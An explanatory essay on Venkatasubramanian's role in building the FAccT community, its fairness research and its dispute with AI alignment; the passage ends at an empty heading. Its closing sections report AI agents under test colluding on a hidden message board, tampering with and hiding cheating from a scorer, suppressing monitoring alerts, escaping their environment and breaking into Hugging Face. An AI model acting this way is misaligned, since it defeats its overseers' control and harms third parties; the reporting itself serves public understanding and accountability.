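# Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the building of the FAccT research community

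## From workshop to conference, and what Venkatasubramanian did

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic meeting about computer systems that help decide who is hired, who gets a loan and whom the police visit. ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists. The conference first met in New York in 2018 and grew out of FAT/ML, a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that began in 2014. Its core subject is algorithmic fairness, which concerns whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and how to measure and correct those that do not.

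Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of computer science and data science at Brown University, helped run the workshops and then the conference. His background is in algorithms and computational geometry (the design of algorithms for points, shapes and distances), according to *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, a biography published by Data & Society, a research institute on whose board he sits. He was at the University of Utah when the workshops became a conference, and in 2021–2022 he worked for the White House's science office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and helped write its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

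### The first workshop, 2014

Machine learning programs infer rules from past examples. An employer can train one on the résumés of people it hired before and use it to sort new applicants. A lender can do the same with old loans, and a police force with arrest records. But the program also picks up any prejudice that shaped the examples. Deleting the column for race does little, because other columns, such as the applicant's postcode, correlate with race. So a company can discriminate without anyone there meaning to. The rule may also be too complicated for anyone to read, so a rejected applicant may never learn the reason.

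In early 2014 President Obama gave his advisers 90 days to study big data. Their report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, warned of discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent and of an "impenetrable set of algorithms", and called for research into the dangers of "encoding discrimination in automated decisions". Two researchers, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, responded with a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, scheduled for 12 December 2014 during the machine learning conference now known as NeurIPS. In the workshop's abstract, they asked their colleagues which formal properties should count as fairness, how to build classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that people can interpret, and whether anyone could test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy.

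Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who was then writing a book on these questions, spoke on the closing panel in Montreal and described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). By her account, the participants had varied backgrounds from the start. Hanna Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning specialists. Michael Tschantz reported experiments he had done with Anupam Datta on simulated web users who differed only in sex. Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an agency prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work with civil rights groups in Washington.

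In her account, O'Neil mentions Venkatasubramanian only as a co-author. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, presented joint work with him and Carlos Scheidegger on finding and removing the traces of attributes such as race in data. O'Neil does not say whether Venkatasubramanian attended, and she thanks "Solon and Moritz" for the organising.

### Organising the workshops, 2015 to 2018

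He joined the organisers the next year. The second workshop met in Lille, France, on 11 July 2015, during the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The call for papers, which the Slovene blog Podatkovje reposted as *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), lists seven organisers: Barocas, Friedler, Hardt, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach. All five newcomers had given or co-authored a talk in Montreal, so Hardt and Barocas had evidently recruited from their own programme. Venkatasubramanian also moderated the closing panel, according to ICML's schedule (2015).

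His most substantial documented job for FAT/ML came in 2016. FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* (2016) lists him as one of six organisers and, with Friedler, as co-chair of the programme committee. The two of them were in charge of choosing papers for the third workshop, in New York on 18 November. The organisers already invited papers on some doubts about the enterprise, including who decides what counts as fair once fairness becomes a machine learning objective, and whether there are dangers in turning questions of fairness into computational problems. Three members of the programme committee, Christo Wilson, Kristian Lum and Fernando Diaz, later held senior posts at the conference.

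A workshop on data and algorithmic transparency ran alongside FAT/ML in New York that year. In *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, a post from CITP, a Princeton policy centre, the organisers hoped for the "start of a new, interdisciplinary community". FAT/ML was the longest-running of several such efforts, and the later conference drew on more than one of them.

Venkatasubramanian may well have stayed on as an organiser of the workshop after 2016, but there is no evidence either way. A research group's publication list, MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*, places the fourth workshop in Halifax, Canada, in August 2017, but no list of its organisers has been found. FAT/ML (2018) issued the call for the fifth, in Stockholm in July 2018, without naming any organisers. FAccTRec's *Committee* does list him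 on the programme committee of a sister workshop on recommender systems in 2017. His news page at the University of Utah lists no committee work for the workshop or the conference, but most of its months are blank, including February 2018, when he taught a tutorial at the first conference.

### What the move to a conference changed

In *Announcing a new Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* (2017), danah boyd told a mailing list of internet researchers that the workshop was giving rise to a conference called FAT*. The asterisk, a programmer's wildcard, suited a conference with several predecessors. According to FAT* (2018), these included FAT/ML and workshops on recommender systems, on data and algorithmic transparency, and on ethics in language processing.

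The most practical change was in how papers were published. FAT/ML took four-page papers and treated them as non-archival, meaning that acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could publish the same work elsewhere. Computer scientists build careers largely on papers in conference proceedings, so a non-archival workshop could bring people together without doing much for their prospects. FAT* took full papers, including extended versions of workshop papers, and published them in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*.

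Scholars who publish in journals have the opposite problem, because a journal may refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. The organisers kept a non-archival option for them, which boyd called "key" for anyone planning a journal submission. At least one group, Natasha Duarte and two colleagues, seems to have used it. Their paper on automated content moderation takes up one page of the proceedings, while the papers around it run to a dozen or more.

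The organisers also changed reviewing, dividing submissions into six tracks so that people who knew a subject would judge the papers on it. The legal scholar Ryan Calo and boyd ran the track on law, policy and social science, according to the committee list from ACM FAccT. ACM FAT* (2020) went further, with separate selection committees for computer science, for the social sciences and humanities, and for law, though its chairs still described computer science as the centre of the programme.

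According to ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020), ACM had become the conference's affiliate and publisher by January 2019, and the conference's name changed from FAT* to FAccT on 25 January 2020. That year's meeting opened in Barcelona two days later, still as FAT*, and the new name came into use straight after the meeting.

### Size and money

The organisers of the first conference expected more than 450 people at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, for 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. The press release with these figures listed the funders as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai (FAT* 2018). Tschantz and Datta's experiments at the first workshop had been on Google's advertising system, so the field was taking money from a company it investigated. The conference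 later adopted by-laws asking sponsorship fundraisers to aim for no single sponsor supplying more than 20 per cent of the total.

Submissions to the conference rose from 162 in 2019 to 290 in 2020 and 328 in 2021, according to the 2021 programme chairs (ACM FAccT, 2021). They accepted 82 of the 2021 submissions, nearly five times the number of papers at the first meeting. Attendance passed 600 in 2020, according to the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre whose research director co-chaired the 2021 meeting. The ten funders in 2021 were DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Twitter and four foundations. The conference has been held every year since. The 2025 meeting in Athens was the eighth, according to the blog that published ACM FAccT's *Announcing the FAccT 2026 Call for Papers*.

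### His part in the conference

Barocas was general chair of the 2018 conference, and Friedler and Wilson chaired its programme committee. Venkatasubramanian had less senior roles, as one of more than forty other committee members and as a press contact with Kroll. ACM FAccT's published programme also lists his tutorial on auditing black-box models and a paper he co-authored on predictive policing.

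Venkatasubramanian took on a more senior role in 2019. He co-chaired the doctoral consortium, a session for PhD students, with Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam. ACM FAccT also lists him among the seven members of the Executive Committee, with Barocas, Friedler, Timnit Gebru, Brent Hecht, Lum and Wilson. The general chairs that year were boyd and Jamie Morgenstern.

The Executive Committee runs the conference between meetings. According to ACM FAccT, its members seek bids to host and chair future meetings, select the programme chairs and pass on experience to each year's organisers. A larger Steering Committee advises them. It also votes on general chairs and locations, and nobody can amend the by-laws without it.

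The Executive Committee's main surviving document from 2019 is a strategic plan, which its members agreed on 15 January and the Steering Committee ratified on 31 January. In it, ACM FAccT (2019) set itself eight goals, including to be a home for both computer scientists and the other disciplines the subject needs, to stay independent, and to "avoid being an island" within computer science. The conference would welcome a wide range of systems, problems and methods, provided the problems were "realistic over the near-term". It would exclude work on "purely hypothetical" problems and work that did not engage deeply with the social side of its problems. On its face, this excludes research on dangers from systems nobody has yet built. Venkatasubramanian was on the Executive Committee that year and shares responsibility for the plan, but there is no sign of who drafted which part.

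From 2020 he no longer appears in the organising lists. He is not on the programme committee of FAT* (2020), and the printed programme of ACM FAT* (2020) lists him only as the co-author of a paper. The 2021 chairs thanked dozens of organisers by name, but not him. They also thanked "the entire Executive Committee" without naming its members, so he may still have been on it. The conference lists him among the committee's former members, without dates. Terms at the time normally ran for two years, so he probably left in 2020 or 2021. The same list gives his affiliation as Utah and Lum's as the University of Pennsylvania, where Lum took up a post after the 2019 list. If the affiliations date from each person's departure, he left before moving to Brown.

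It is unclear whether he ever sat on the Steering Committee. He is not among the 38 members that ACM FAccT listed in 2026, and the conference thanks former members without naming them. Under the by-laws, members of the Executive Committee are mostly people who have chaired a conference, its programme or its diversity work, and otherwise come from the Steering Committee. He had held none of those chairs in 2018 or 2019, so under these rules he would most likely have come from the Steering Committee. But the Steering Committee ratified the by-laws only in January 2020, when he was already on the Executive Committee, and they also allow ad hoc appointments.

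In 2025 he returned to give a keynote, a criticism of the community he had helped to organise.

### Who founded FAccT

In its biography of Venkatasubramanian, Data & Society calls him "a founding member of the FAccT conference", though he sits on its board and may have written the wording himself. He has also said that "we created FAccT". Others hold similar titles, including Friedler, who is listed as a co-founder of the conference in *About Us*, the team page of a project on surveillance.

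Hardt and Barocas started the workshop, while Barocas, Friedler and Wilson ran the first conference, so who counts as a founder depends on which event is taken as the founding. Barocas has the strongest claim under any definition, since he helped organise the first three workshops, was general chair in 2018 and sat on the Executive Committee in 2019. Venkatasubramanian's claim rests on his continued involvement. Of the seven people who organised the 2015 workshop, only he, Barocas and Friedler were on the Executive Committee in 2019. Hardt was by then one of many track chairs.

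That is enough to justify "founding member", and "we created FAccT" is fair if "we" means a group of perhaps ten people. It would be wrong to call him the founder. A stronger claim for any one member would depend on evidence of who first proposed turning the workshop into a conference, or who argued for it in the months before boyd's announcement, and the committee lists don't show either.

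## The view of harm and accountability that the community developed

Between 2014 and 2019 Venkatasubramanian wrote several papers with other organisers of the workshops and the conference. They first studied tables of data and the decisions that a program makes from them, but by 2019 they were arguing that nobody can judge whether a program is fair without also studying the court or company that uses it. Following sociologists of technology, they used the term "sociotechnical system" for the technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it.

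### Measuring decisions

American law recognises a kind of unintended discrimination called disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. The usual way to spot it in hiring is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, according to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022). If an employer hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact, which isn't illegal in itself because the employer can still argue that the business needs the hiring rule.

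Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this ratio into a definition that a computer can check. Venkatasubramanian was the corresponding author. They wanted to know whether a set of data could lead to such a gap, without seeing the employer's program, so they tested whether each applicant's sex could be guessed from the other columns. In the example, the hiring decision itself helps predict sex. Someone who guesses that everyone hired is a man and everyone rejected is a woman will be wrong about 30% of the women and 50% of the men, an average error of 40%, against 50% for a coin toss. If no program can guess better than a coin toss, no hiring rule that relies on those columns can select men and women at very different rates. Feldman and colleagues also showed how to alter the columns until the guessing fails, with some loss of accuracy.

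But the ratio can't show whether a gap is unjust. The men in the example may have been better qualified, or the employer may have measured qualifications badly. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguished three things that earlier work had conflated. In their example of college admissions, the "construct space" contains the qualities a college would ideally judge, such as intelligence or grit. The "observed space" contains what it can measure, such as test scores, and the "decision space" contains the outcomes, such as admission or rejection. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so every method for making decisions fair relies on an assumption about it.

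One assumption, which they named "what you see is what you get", is that the scores closely track the real qualities. A college that believes this should treat applicants with similar scores alike. Another is "we're all equal", meaning that ability has much the same distribution in every group, or that the college should act as if it did. Under this assumption, the college should admit each group at a similar rate. But if a test understates one group's ability, treating equal scores equally carries the error into admissions, and if the groups really do differ in the relevant ability, equal admission rates turn away better-qualified people from one of them. Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether an algorithm is fair. The admissions data alone can't settle that disagreement, but outside evidence may help. The paper cites research suggesting that some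 verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for Black applicants.

### When predictions shape their own data

Both papers take the data as given, but what a police force knows about crime depends partly on where it sent its officers. Predictive policing programs use past incidents to choose where to patrol, and whatever the officers find goes into the records for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed that this loop can go wrong even if every officer is unprejudiced. Venkatasubramanian was again the corresponding author, and the paper appeared at the 2018 conference.

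They modelled the records as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the process runs as follows:

1. The urn starts with balls of two colours, one colour for each district, to represent past incidents.
2. Each day the program draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the district of that colour.
3. The officer finds an incident there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
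4. The program puts the ball back. If the officer found an incident, it adds another ball of the same colour.

The officer in this model records crime accurately, but nobody records crime in the district the officer didn't visit. Even if the two districts have identical crime rates, the patrols settle at a random split between them rather than half and half. The probability of each split depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

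Now suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or about 52%. If the urn holds *a* balls for A and *b* for B, the next new ball belongs to B with probability 0.11*b* / (0.10*a* + 0.11*b*). From an even start, 52.4% of new balls belong to B, which is the right share. But as those balls accumulate, the officer visits B more often, so B produces more incidents because of both its higher crime rate and the extra visits. By the time B gets 52.4% of the patrols, it supplies 54.8% of the new incidents. In effect, the program counts the difference in crime twice. At 60% of patrols, B supplies 62.3% of new incidents, and at 90% it supplies 90.8%. No split short of 100% is stable, and they proved that the patrols end up entirely in B with probability 1.

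The proof concerns the very long run, however. With rates this close, an urn that began with 50 balls of each colour would need roughly 7,000 new incidents to reach a 60–40 split, which would take a lone officer more than a century. The drift is much faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the program discards old records, because records from recent patrols then make up more of the data. Calls from residents limit the drift, since people report crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If accurate reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the paper's formula gives B a share of 53.6%, barely above the correct figure.

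For a more realistic test, they used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled from police records and public health surveys. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, while another chosen at random had 7. Estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69 incidents a day against 2.36, so the first district should have received 61.0% of the patrols sent to the two. When the simulation used only officers' discoveries, its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days. The same happened when they compared it with the district that had the second-most incidents, where the right share was 56.7%. Adding residents' reports reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right shares.

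Their correction discards some discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to A, the program has a 90% chance of ignoring each incident that officers find there and a 10% chance of ignoring each one they find in B. The extra deletions cancel out the extra visits. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, B would supply 52.4% of the new records however the patrols were currently split. A police force could filter the data this way before feeding them to PredPol, without changing the program. In the simulations, the corrected allocations stayed close to the right shares, though with a good deal of noise.

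This evidence all comes from models and simulations. The correction also depends on the generous assumption that officers and residents record crime at its true rate wherever they are. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that without this assumption the correction might fail and the feedback might continue. For example, if officers search people more readily in one district, adjusting for the number of visits won't remove the difference.

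### Five traps

The officer in the urn model goes wherever the program sends them, but real officials can ignore a program or follow it only when it suits them. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that computer scientists miss this because they learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, a habit called abstraction. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian were among the five authors, and the criticism also applied to their own earlier work.

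"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five "traps" and suggests that designers check for them in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. Its main example is a bail risk score, which judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The score predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear in court.

A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial might ask researchers for a risk score. It could instead release by default everyone charged with a non-violent offence. Researchers who begin with the software never compare the two options, a mistake known as the solutionism trap. They may also miss that people often fail to appear in court because they are poor, in which case the score partly measures poverty.

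If the county goes ahead, the score will change how the court works. Some judges may defer to it because it looks rigorous, while others may resent it. Defendants may lie on the questionnaire once they know it asks how many of their friends have been arrested. After an election, a new government may use the tool to keep people in jail, though it was intended to get them out. Selbst and colleagues called this the ripple effect trap. They recommended pilot studies, which could show before a full launch whether judges follow the tool's advice.

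The county must also define a fair score, and in doing so it risks the formalism trap, the belief that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score. ProPublica journalists called it unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Mathematicians can prove that such definitions conflict, but they can't show mathematically which one a court should give up. Fairness also includes procedure, such as a defence lawyer's chance to challenge a score before the judge.

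The researchers could save time by adapting a program that another county uses, or one that an employer uses to sort résumés. Programmers prize code that works anywhere, but the consequences of a mistake depend on where the code is used. An employer who passes a weak candidate has to hold one more interview, whereas wrongly rating a defendant as high-risk can keep that person in jail. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" calls this the portability trap and borrows an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

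"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes the framing trap, in which designers test an algorithm for fairness without modelling the whole system that produces the outcome. Suppose a risk score recommends releasing 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, but judges detain 5 of those 60 in one group and 20 in the other. The recommendations are equal, but the court releases 55 people from one group and 40 from the other. Because the court decides who is released, the paper calls for designers to include judges' behaviour in the system they test.

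Selbst and colleagues supported their claims with examples and earlier sociology, not new experiments. They described judges' unassisted decisions as full of openings for bias, and didn't claim that judges do better unaided. Their advice on how much context to include is the weakest part of the argument. They accepted that nobody can model everything, and proposed including at least one social element alongside the technical one. A study that included the judge would meet that standard even if it left out the police and prosecutors, who decide which defendants reach the judge.

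Their questions are still useful. For instance, they show a limit of the Oakland study, whose correction sends patrols in proportion to drug use but does not address whether a city should respond to drug use with patrols. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* has since turned the traps into a list of questions for software developers.

### Who answers for an algorithm

An earlier document had dealt with what a developer owes the public. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, defined accountability as a duty to report, explain or justify an algorithm's decisions and to mitigate the harm they do. They rejected "the algorithm did it" as an excuse, and set out five principles:

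- Responsibility: people can seek redress for harm, and a named person inside the organisation must deal with it in good time.
- Explainability: the developer can explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: the developer identifies and records sources of error and uncertainty.
- Auditability: outsiders can examine and criticise how the system behaves.
- Fairness: decisions don't have discriminatory or unjust effects on different groups.

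A developer would apply these by writing a social impact statement, revising it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publishing it when the system goes live. In the statement, the developer has to say who can order changes, what happens if the system has unintended effects, and how the system will be shut down when active development ends. Other suggested steps include checking a random sample of the data by hand and publishing the error rate, comparing error rates between groups, and letting researchers send test cases to the system.

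The document calls for much more openness than the 2014 test, which let an employer keep its program secret. It also advises anyone building an automated decision tool to use a "fairness-aware" algorithm and directs them to a collection on the FAT/ML website. This advice is close to the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues would later warn against. The bigger weakness is that developers write their own statements and the document sets no penalty for a bad one.

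Venkatasubramanian probably played a modest part in the document. He is one of thirteen authors, and the blog post *Making algorithms accountable* credits the proposal only to the first two, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Friedler. The other names are in nearly alphabetical order, so his place among them is little evidence of how much he contributed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now lists the document in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

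### The objection that this turns ethics into mathematics

Some observers of the first conference thought that its researchers were turning a moral subject into a technical one. Benthall (2018), in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, called this the "mathematization of ethics" and described well-meaning people offering technical fixes for social and economic problems. One of his examples was a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial facial recognition worked less well on women and on darker-skinned people, and worst on darker-skinned women. Some of the companies then made their products more accurate. Part of the audience saw this as a victory, while others couldn't celebrate an improvement in surveillance, and more precise measurement of the errors wouldn't settle that disagreement.

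The objection fits the 2014 paper best, since its authors took one number from the law and adjusted data to satisfy it. It is less convincing against the later mathematical work. Friedler and colleagues used mathematics to make explicit the moral assumptions other researchers had left unstated. The urn model shows that honest officers with accurate records can still produce a badly skewed map of crime, which would be hard to establish without a model. Benthall himself credited computer scientists with showing that definitions of fairness conflict and that choosing between them is therefore political.

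A year later, Selbst and colleagues conceded much of the rest. One of their examples of the formalism trap is the four-fifths measure from the 2014 paper. In law, a low ratio only starts the case. The employer can reply that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the worker can answer that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A program that checks only the ratio leaves out both of these arguments.

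They also warned that a formula in code stays fixed while people go on arguing about what fairness requires. The four-fifths rule has since become an example, because a program with 0.8 written into it does not reflect the legal dispute over the rule. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, declared that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The agency responsible for the guidelines has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion leaves the Act unchanged, and workers can still bring claims of disparate impact, as the National Law Review (2026) pointed out.

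Selbst and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using mathematics, but to treat each formula as one group's proposal and leave the question open until the people affected had a say. This answers the charge about method well, but the problem persisted in practice. Three years later, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) described how popular fairness toolkits had built in the four-fifths rule without its legal context.

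Benthall also wrote that companies would have business reasons to be unfair even if fairness were technically possible, and that few papers at the conference criticised them directly. Selbst and colleagues did discuss how powerful companies determine which version of a technology wins. But they wrote their checklist for researchers and designers who already want a fair result, and a defendant or job applicant can't use it to force an unwilling company to be fair.

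## How the community came to stand apart from AI alignment

FAccT's researchers mostly study programs that people already use. The alignment community studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many of its members took up the subject because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

### Separate beginnings

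In 2014, the year of the first FAT/ML workshop, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that superintelligent machines might out-manipulate human leaders and develop weapons nobody could understand. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, they wrote that the short-term impact of AI depended on who controlled it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The workshop's organisers were concerned with the short-term impact of programs that employers, lenders and police forces controlled and were using on other people.

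Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the alignment community to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their worries into engineering problems, such as reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

The two groups also published in different places. FAccT and a conference on AI, ethics and society both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that alignment researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own and often publish preprints and blog posts.

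The two communities also drew on different sources of money, though much of it came from technology fortunes. FAccT relied on companies and foundations such as MacArthur. Work on catastrophic risk had a major funder in Open Philanthropy, which is financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats existential risk as a priority. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2019, FAccT's leaders, including Venkatasubramanian, adopted the plan that excluded "purely hypothetical" problems.

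### The dispute of 2023

The separation became a public quarrel after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter, published that month, that called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as Kaste reported in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*.

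FAccT met in Chicago in June, and its Executive Committee published its own statement on the FAccT website. Other members also signed it, including Venkatasubramanian and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The signers wrote about algorithms that deny people life-saving health care and language models that worsen misinformation. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," they told policymakers.

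They didn't mention extinction or criticise anyone who had, and described their research as covering systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". Nelson went further on Twitter. According to VentureBeat, she cited a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future hazards deserved urgent attention.

Venkatasubramanian was much blunter that October. In a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that the effective altruists' focus on cataclysm was "speculative science fiction" and bordered on "fearmongering". He asked what the basis for their claims was and how likely they were to come true. He also objected that the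 funders' influence was "all kind of hidden".

The complaint about hidden influence could be justified even if the risk were real. The head of Horizon, the nonprofit that placed the fellows, replied that it pursued no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing a range of views.

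He seems to have remained sceptical. In July 2025 Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI's opportunities, threats* introduced a video interview with him by listing fears that AI would take away creativity, eliminate jobs or take over the planet. The university wrote that he believes "many of those fears are overblown", but did not specify which.

### The argument for acting early

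The case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on today's AI systems being able to cause it. AI capabilities are growing fast, and developers can use each generation of systems to help build the next, so the safety record of current models may be a poor guide to later ones. A system more capable than its makers might pursue a goal they never intended and prevent them from correcting it. Societies usually learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so waiting for documented harm could mean waiting too long.

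Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, said in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 80 million deaths on average, before counting future generations. On this argument, alignment researchers only have to show that the probability of catastrophe isn't negligible, even if catastrophe is unlikely.

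The weak point in this calculation is the probability. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the same calculation gives 8,000 expected deaths, and many ordinary problems are worse than that. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past frequency to use, and the estimate has to rest on arguments about how future systems will behave. Venkatasubramanian was questioning this estimate when he asked about likelihood and certainty.

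### Whether a risk needs a record of harm

Some of Venkatasubramanian's own research, such as the urn model of predictive policing, predicted harms before they were documented. Chan, Salganik and colleagues wrote in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a 2023 FAccT paper, that researchers on fairness and accountability had emphasised anticipating harms as well as responding to them. The disagreement with AI alignment researchers is therefore over how much support a prediction needs. Anyone could check the urn model's few assumptions and run it on police data from Oakland, whereas arguments about extinction require assumptions about machines that don't exist yet.

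Some of those assumptions are now easier to check. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They described what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

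About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some also tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer, though they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

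This answers part of the 2023 question well. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's restrictions and cooperated in pursuit of a score on a hacking test, which is reward hacking on a large scale. "Science fiction" no longer fairly describes that behaviour. But the break-in doesn't establish the probability of extinction. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the harm was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported Hugging Face's statement that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. An alignment researcher could reply that an early warning would look like this, and that a break-in with irreversible consequences would come too late to be useful as evidence.

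A longer record of incidents would help. METR wants companies to log them and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The fear of losing control of agents will be harder to defend if they evade controls less often as training and safeguards improve, and easier to defend if evasion increases with capability despite those efforts. Neither result would give a reliable estimate of the risk of extinction, so some of this disagreement will probably persist.

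### The model or the company

Wijk and colleagues set out to explain the agents' behaviour. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine whether the company's safeguards were effective or its planned fixes adequate. Researchers who take a sociotechnical view, as Venkatasubramanian does, see those omitted questions as a large part of what needs explaining.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took them up in a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices, Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during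 testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each one.

In this account, a company must answer for what its software does, much as in the accountability principles Venkatasubramanian had co-signed. It helps Bonta's case that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

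OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That defence has some support, since Anthropic has reported similar incidents and METR has documented dozens more across the major companies. If different companies keep seeing the same behaviour, the cause may be how they all train these models or weak safeguards across the industry.

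A rule that requires better monitoring can fail if the model defeats the monitor. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta used that finding against OpenAI. Alignment research addresses that problem, but it won't protect anyone if a company ignores the results.

The most useful evidence would come from companies that run similar models under different safeguards. If the more careful companies had few escapes, that would favour Bonta's reading, while frequent escapes everywhere would suggest that the models were the harder problem. The lawsuit could establish whether OpenAI ignored warnings, which remains an allegation, but not whether a more careful company could control a more capable model.

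### Whether one risk crowds out the other

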